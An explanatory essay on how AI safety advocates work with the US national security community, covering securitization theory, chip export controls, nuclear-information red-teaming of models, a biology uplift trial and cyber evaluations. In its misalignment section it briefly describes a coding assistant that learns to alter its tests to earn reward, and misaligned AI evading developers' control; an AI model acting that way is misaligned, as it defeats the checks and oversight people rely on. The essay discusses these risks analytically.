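# AI safety and the national security community: partnership and the risks of securitization

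## What does it mean to make AI safety a national security matter?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Safety advocates are the researchers, funders, companies and campaigners whose main aim is to prevent such catastrophes. In the United States, many of them now work with the national security community, meaning the defense and intelligence officials, diplomats, weapons scientists and legislators who protect the country against hostile states and armed groups. The two groups have worked together to limit the sale of AI chips to China, defend against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and guard AI companies from spies. Some of the advocates' allies are China hawks, who favor confronting or constraining China as a strategic rival and may care little about AI safety for its own sake.

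The partnership gives safety advocates access to state power, but critics think the harms outweigh that benefit. They argue that treating AI as a national security matter pushes countries into an arms race, draws attention away from AI failures that involve no adversary, and makes it harder for rival states to cooperate. Much of the dispute is about what happens to a problem once a government treats it as a security matter, which political scientists have a theory to explain.

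### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde proposed that people turn something into a security problem by declaring it one, a process they called securitization. It has five parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out using the book's own definitions. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, which is most often a state but possibly an industry, a religious community or the climate. The actor asks for extraordinary measures that the normal rules would not allow, such as emergency powers or the use of force. An audience, which may be the public or only a few members of the elite, has to accept the claim. If it does not, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

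Securitization theory describes a change in how a problem is handled politically, whether or not the threat is real. Securitizing a problem removes it from ordinary politics, where people weigh it against other goods, under known procedures and usually in public. An official can securitize a grave danger or a trivial one. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments treat traffic deaths as an ordinary policy problem, while they have fought wars and suspended civil rights over terrorism.

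For AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, draw the line roughly as follows. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and their test results. They count that as ordinary politics, since drug makers and the aviation industry live with similar duties. A system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. In practice the line is blurrier than this. Biden's order rested the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry in the national defense, so even the ordinary measure depended on a security power. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

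Wæver was wary of securitization. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) he wrote that an official who invokes security claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary", and that power holders can always try this to gain control of an issue. He also doubted that anyone could separate the word "security" from its history of states defending themselves against threats. Other scholars think some problems, such as climate change, are dire enough that governments should securitize them and mobilize accordingly. Safety advocates who seek out defense officials are betting that much the same is true of AI.

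### One danger, described twice

Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a person with little scientific background through making a virus that spreads as easily as influenza and kills far more of the people who catch it. An American official and an international group of scientists might both call this a threat to survival but ask for different responses.

| | A threat to the nation | A threat to humanity |
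|---|---|---|
| Actor | The president's national security adviser | Scientists from several countries |
| Threat | A hostile state or terrorist group uses the model to attack Americans | An outbreak crosses every border, whoever started it and whichever country's model helped |
| Referent object | The United States | All of humanity |
| Audience | The president, Congress, American voters | Every government with a leading AI developer on its territory, rivals included |
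| Measures that seem justified | Screening of DNA orders; classified tests of American models; a ban on foreign access; spying on foreign labs; secret research on the virus | Screening of DNA orders; the same tests for American and Chinese models; safeguards shared with rivals; international inspection; a halt to models that nobody can make safe |

Securitization is called macrosecuritization when the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state. Buzan and Waever introduced the term in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009).

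The two descriptions overlap. Screening DNA orders makes sense under both, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government that requires it only to protect its own citizens also protects everybody else. They make the same point about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the US government forces companies to guard their weights because it fears China, it also keeps the weights from terrorists.

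The descriptions conflict on other measures. Giving Chinese developers a good method for making models refuse dangerous requests looks like helping a competitor if the goal is to protect the nation, but if the goal is to protect humanity, withholding the method leaves one more route to the virus open. Secret American research on the pathogen may seem prudent in Washington but look like a weapons program to Chinese officials, who may then start their own. Scholars call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

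Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the referent object (what is being protected) than on how people frame the threat and which measures they then adopt. The virus example only partly supports this. An official would take many of the same measures whichever referent object they chose, but the choice largely determines whether they treat Chinese labs as partners or targets.

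The same researchers coded twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical groups and news outlets to compare how they discuss AI. The technical groups wrote mostly about humanity, while the government bodies wrote more about the nation. Some government texts described threats, with a named adversary and an urgent need to act. Others described risks, meaning diffuse conditions that might lead to harm and that call for safety margins and steady management. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, 10.7% of the codes concerned militarization and 3.3% concerned regulation, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. In Biden's executive order, 1.6% concerned militarization and 20.3% concerned regulation. The set of texts is small and hand-picked, and word counts are a poor guide to what agencies later do, but the results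 suggest that officials can discuss AI and national security without describing an enemy.

It is harder to rally people around humanity than around a nation. Buzan and Waever observe that states easily cast each other as threats, while speakers who appeal on behalf of the whole world struggle to find an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of past appeals of this kind. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that such appeals are securitizing moves like any other, and that they could be used to justify surveillance on a planetary scale and to present the interests of powerful states as those of humanity.

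### Which AI risks have a human enemy?

The virus story is an example of misuse, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for malicious ends. Misuse already happens. According to the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. The British defense think tank RUSI cites Anthropic's account in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026).

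Model theft also involves a human adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or a disloyal employee who copies the weights. The theft hurts nobody directly, but the thief can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't switch off the stolen copy.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended. For example, if a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, the assistant may learn to alter the tests. Nobody attacked the company, so there is no one to deter or arrest. A paper for a defense audience from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stresses that misalignment can arise from training with no adversary involved and may get worse as systems become more capable (CNAS, 2026). The paper also covers adversarial compromise,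 in which an enemy tampers with a system. A compromised model can behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help detect both, so an investigator may not know at first whether an enemy is involved.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This doesn't require a human enemy, since a misaligned system might evade its developers without anyone's help. A thief might also run a stolen model with no oversight, or a malicious user might deliberately set a system loose.

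These differences matter because security work is mostly about opponents. When the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners about AI, it sought people with experience in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, military planning, diplomacy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misuse and theft are clearly part of what such people already work on, but misalignment is not, or at least not obviously.

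### The American security institutions

A civilian regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration usually proposes a rule, takes public comment, publishes the final rule and defends it in court. The institutions described below can do things that a civilian regulator cannot.

The Defense Department is an enormous customer, and it can punish a supplier. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". That label can shut a firm out of defense work, and Anthropic sued over it.

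Intelligence agencies can find out what a foreign laboratory is building and warn an American company that spies are inside its network. Their standing in AI policy rose in October 2026, when President Trump announced a White House AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence leads it, but it is not purely a security body. Its other head is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The president also said that it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

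The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their scientists know weapons secrets that few others may legally see. An outside tester can ask a model how to build a nuclear bomb, but would need that knowledge to tell whether a detailed answer is right.

The Commerce Department administers export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods and technology abroad, even though it looks like a civilian agency. Congress exempted those controls from the usual public notice and comment, so the department can act quickly. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily cut off only foreign nationals, so it temporarily suspended access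 for all customers. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and Britain has also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI reads both name changes as signs of securitization.

The State Department negotiates with other governments, including rivals, and can bring the United States into binding agreements. A regulator can exchange information with its foreign counterparts but cannot make such commitments for the country.

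In Congress, the armed services committees write the annual defense authorization bill. It has passed every year for more than 60 years, so legislators attach measures to it that would stall on their own. The intelligence committees oversee secret programs that most other members never see.

An executive order of June 2026 shows how a security approach can differ from a regulator's even when the task is the same. Under the order, the US government may preview certain models before anyone else does. The preview is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models and evaluate them under a published law. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to examine models, but objects that outsiders cannot see the American criteria.

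### The case for partnership and the case against

Supporters of partnership point to the powers and resources the state already has. Export controls and defense contracts exist today, whereas a new AI regulator would need a law that Congress has not passed. Security agencies also have far more money than any charity, and secret information about what rivals are doing and about the weapons a model might help someone build. Both parties care about national security, so a Republican who distrusts regulation may still vote to keep dangerous technology from terrorists or from China. A national effort can also come before an international one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first gave up their biological weapons programs for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

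Opponents think these powers come with habits that make AI more dangerous. If AI is seen as a contest with China, caution looks like falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into all-or-nothing questions of national survival, and finds that the major AI companies have adopted the same language in their submissions to the government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race and of existential risk is already being used to justify deploying military AI faster, under weaker safety standards than those that long governed nuclear systems. Critics also worry about secrecy, because outsiders cannot correct a decision if they are not allowed to read the reasons for it. They expect security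 officials to focus on threats from adversaries and neglect misalignment, which can cause harm without one. Even within cybersecurity, RUSI warns, a fixation on the most advanced models may distract from basic defenses such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

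## How did safety advocates and China hawks come to back the same chip export controls?

In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that cut China off from the best American chips for training AI. Safety advocates and China hawks have both defended the controls since. If safety advocates brought them about, the controls are the partnership's most consequential act, but people disagree about how much credit or blame the advocates deserve.

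### From a think tank to the White House

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million to Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", its program for preventing AI catastrophes. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy later gave another $42 million, which brought the total to more than $100 million, according to CSET.

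Several people from CSET joined the Biden administration. Matheny took senior technology posts in the White House, then left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan went to the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan became a White House adviser on AI. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic.

The best evidence of what they did in office comes from Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official who took over the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the spring of 2022. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Estevez recalls hearing from White House officials soon after he arrived, including Chhabra and Matheny over breakfast. The White House wanted to restrict more products than Commerce did. In the same article,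 several former officials say Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill were central to getting the chip strategy through.

CSET alumni pressed for the controls from inside the government, but Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* goes further, claiming that the controls gave "every indication" of CSET's careful direction. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and it supplies much of the funding for AI safety. The article infers CSET's direction from the posts its alumni held and from their earlier writing about using export controls to slow Chinese AI. Those facts are accurate, but they don't show that the think tank or its funder directed the controls.

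CSET's advice also differed from what the government did. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, proposed restricting chipmaking machines so that China would keep buying foreign chips, which democracies could then withhold from particular users. The Biden administration restricted both the machines and the chips. It also had many reasons of its own to act. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) names the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as an architect of the controls, and the first Trump administration had already moved against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei.

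RAND's role in AI policy under Matheny is better documented, but it concerns Biden's 2023 executive order on AI rather than chip controls. A critical letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. By then Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

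Critics see a network funded by a single donor, Moskovitz, who also had a financial interest in AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500 million before he moved it to his charity in 2025. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the law used to hire him.

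### Different reasons for the same rule

The controls were officially about weapons. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms are supposed to share technology with the armed forces. According to Lawfare, BIS argued that this policy makes it hard to tell which products will end up in military hands. A ban on sales to military buyers alone would therefore let some products reach the armed forces through civilian firms.

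Sullivan had announced a broader aim three weeks earlier, in a speech that JD Supra quotes. US policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but he said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra later said that language model development was a big focus of the 2022 controls, but that when officials made their case, people found it easiest to grasp that the chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. He said the chips were used this way, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect. In securitization terms, the audience accepted the controls because of a threat that mattered less to at least some of the officials behind them.

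Safety advocates support the chip controls for a reason that most hawks don't share. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained it in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He argued that if democracies had a clear lead, they could "spend" part of it on learning to understand their models before building the most powerful ones, but that in a close race nobody would dare to wait. However, a lead over China gives American companies time only if they don't use it up racing one another, and the leading American labs are often closer to each other than to any Chinese competitor.

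Other advocates care most about being able to govern large training runs. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, only a handful of companies make them, and training a leading model takes thousands. A government that knows where the chips are knows roughly who could train such a model and can set conditions on the training. Researchers call this approach compute governance. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, researchers first intended it to prevent misuse by anyone, and the focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022.

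Safety advocates and China hawks can agree not to sell China the best chips. They would disagree if Beijing offered to let inspectors monitor its largest training runs in exchange for some of those chips. Someone who mainly wants AI training to be governable might take the deal, but someone more concerned with holding back the Chinese military would refuse, since the army might still get the chips.

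### How the performance threshold works

BIS needed a number to separate the chips it would restrict from those in ordinary computers. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Both give a score of 4,992, which is above the threshold of 4,800.

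In 2022 the restriction covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together, and the threshold is probably the best sign in the rule itself that its drafters had large training runs in mind.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Score (multiplied by 16) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
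|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the chip-to-chip links of the A100 and H100 to get under the 2022 export limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts how BIS closed this loophole in October 2023. BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, a chip's performance score divided by its area, so that nobody could get around the rule with many small chips.

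Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the 2023 rule's lower tier began. Nvidia slowed the chip's arithmetic but gave it faster memory than the H100 has. The slower arithmetic made the H20 poor for training models, but it was very good for running them because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

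In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the export of some model weights. The industry and several allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of it, including the control on weights, until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

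Trump went back and forth on individual chips. His administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bypassed the bureaucracy by dealing directly with the president. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100, more than three times the original control threshold. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule for reviewing such sales case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

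Justifying a policy on security grounds carries this risk because the president decides what security requires, and this president treated the controls partly as something to sell. Safety advocates and hawks also lost in Congress. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got lawmakers to strip the Gain AI Act, another limit on chip sales to China, from the annual defense bill.

The politics then turned against Nvidia. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the next defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). In September Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls while he met Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Congress also began investigating how restricted chips were reaching China. On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking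 Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

By then the administration had tightened the rules itself. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centers. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of computing power on the BIS scale, or about 760 H100s. For comparison, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million points. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS issued the rule but stated that the Treasury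 Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is an unusual disclosure for an issuing agency (BIS 2026).

Congress may now go further. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed adding three chip bills to the defense bill on the day of Huang's hearing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
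- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed these bills. The Chip Security Act comes closest to what compute governance researchers wanted, since a chip that reports its location could help verify an international agreement as well as enforce an embargo. But *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that both Scott and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, spoke of the danger to American national security at the hearing. The coalition for chip controls no longer seems to need safety advocates much.

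### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, so any estimate of their effect is partly a guess. But China does seem to be short of chips. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China had about 15%, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

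The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the embargo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A chip with its share of the server and cooling draws very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, which implies 750,000 to a million chips. That is a lot of chips to smuggle, but about as many as one of the largest American data center campuses holds. China has also bought chips legally. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold it $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026, before shipments stopped.

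The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It is unclear how much of that lag is due to the controls. Chinese labs can learn from published research and train on the output of American models, which narrows the gap whatever chips they have. A chip shortage may also limit how many people can use a Chinese model more than it limits how good the best one is. Chhabra thinks the race would be much tighter without the controls, because China has the engineers and the energy and lacks only the chips. He may be right, but a seven-month lead would not give a cautious American developer much time to spend on safety.

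### Did the controls backfire?

One criticism of the controls is that Chinese engineers responded to the shortage of chips by learning to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which helped them work around the slow links that Nvidia had installed because of the 2022 rule. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

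Amodei answered them in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with how fast training had been getting cheaper everywhere. Companies spend such savings on training smarter models, so a lab that uses chips efficiently gains even more from having more of them. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit commercially if China had fewer chips. Even so, V3 is weak evidence against the current controls, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

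An essay in *The Cairo Review* blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in costs to the chip industry and for Chinese retaliation, including bans on exports of critical minerals. It argues that Chinese AI companies are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that Washington has ruled out a global safety regime by treating them as the enemy. It also quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Beijing has kept objecting, and in July 2026 it denounced the new bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

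Chhabra doesn't consider these companies meaningfully civilian. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese cloud companies already serve the security services and will obviously offer them AI too. He thinks China would have built its own chip industry even without the controls, because it stopped trusting American suppliers after the US moved against ZTE and Huawei, and because in one industry after another it has bought foreign technology only until it could make its own. On this view, the controls can delay China by a few years at most, but he considers that worthwhile because he expects AI to transform military power within that time. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was more skeptical and called export controls "speed bumps".

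This is a better reply to the charge that the controls pushed China toward self-reliance than to the charge that they damaged trust. China might have wanted its own chips regardless, but Sullivan's speech gave Chinese officials good reason to conclude that the United States wanted to hold their country back. *The Cairo Review* probably overstates the damage, since American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI while the controls were in force. But an American who offers to share safety methods with Chinese labs has to explain why the US government is trying to keep chips from them.

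## What has cooperation on biological, cyber and model-theft threats produced?

Only a government can impose export controls, but AI companies can do much of the work against biological, cyber and model-theft threats themselves. The value of partnership on these threats therefore depends on what the government adds. So far it has helped most with testing AI models for nuclear risks and least with the companies' own security, where they probably need its help more.

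### Testing models for weapons knowledge

A company can't check its model's answers about nuclear weapons without classified knowledge. US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out, so the company can't safely pay physicists to write an answer key.

In April 2024 Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's models, which means deliberately trying to make them reveal sensitive nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in one before.

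After a year the two organizations started building a safeguard. According to Anthropic, the technology was easier than getting a national security agency and a private company to share enough information. They did it in four steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate conversations about building weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
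2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations for testing. Starting from examples supplied by the NNSA, it generated artificial prompts instead, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on these prompts, and Anthropic adjusted it and tried again.

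Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the result in August 2025. The classifier had caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures and the overall accuracy of 96.2% imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. A test that small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since almost everybody who asks Claude about nuclear matters is innocent, that rate could produce more false alarms than real catches.

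Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, where it raised false alarms about people discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had to clear them. The only correct detection Anthropic described was of its own testers, who hadn't known the classifier was running. Still, no company could have built the classifier alone, and Anthropic offered the method to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

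Governments have less of a monopoly in biology. They hold secret records of old weapons programs and intelligence about who might be trying to start new ones, but most virology is published, and many virologists work at universities and companies, so a private group can test a good deal by itself.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together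 modeled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They got goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

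The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

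Newer models may help more, and so might any model used by a trained biologist who can spot its mistakes. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied. Much of the worry about AI and biology had rested on written tests in which models outscored experts, and Hong and colleagues give good reason to trust those tests less as a guide to what beginners can do.

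The state had a small role in the trial. National security experts sat with biologists on the board that advised on the design and authorized publication, but the funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity charity. A government could add to the findings by repeating the experiment with trained scientists and current models, and by comparing the results with what it knows about real weapons programs.

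### What governments test before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, now tests models from several companies before public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just how well it refuses.

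Specialists from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which companies can't arrange by themselves. CAISI can also compare unreleased models from different companies, which the companies would be unlikely to let each other do.

However, the improvements that follow from these tests are voluntary. NIST announced the number of evaluations but not their findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests made any model safer. NIST says the agreements are also meant to help the government understand the state of international AI competition, which would interest China hawks whether or not the models were safe.

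Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about its cyber tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In other tests, it must carry out an attack on a simulated network from beginning to end. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had improved on the challenges and improved significantly on the simulated attacks. It completed the whole attack on a network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

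### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers got a similar one. It committed up to $100 million worth of free use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach differential access, meaning that defenders get a dangerous capability first.

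A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together: finding software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks.

Mythos Preview made a real jump on the second skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

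The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise suggests that Glasswing worked, but Anthropic had also just paid for a great deal of searching by companies, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported better results, saying that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks the main gain may be that Mythos Preview usually raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves reviewers a lot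 of time.

The state had little to do with Glasswing. Anthropic chose the participants and supplied the model, while AISI independently measured what the model could do. In June, the US Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend all access to its newest models, which presumably interrupted some of the same defensive work.

A government could help most with organizations that such a program doesn't reach. IAPS notes that Glasswing went to a few major technology companies. A hospital or a small water company may not have anyone who could install the resulting fixes quickly, let alone use Mythos to search for flaws. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals and other organizations could soon face AI-enabled attacks.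 The time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Limiting who may use a model works only if nobody else can get in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that on the day Project Glasswing began, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. A company can cut off that kind of access, but it can't stop someone who has copied the weights from using the model.

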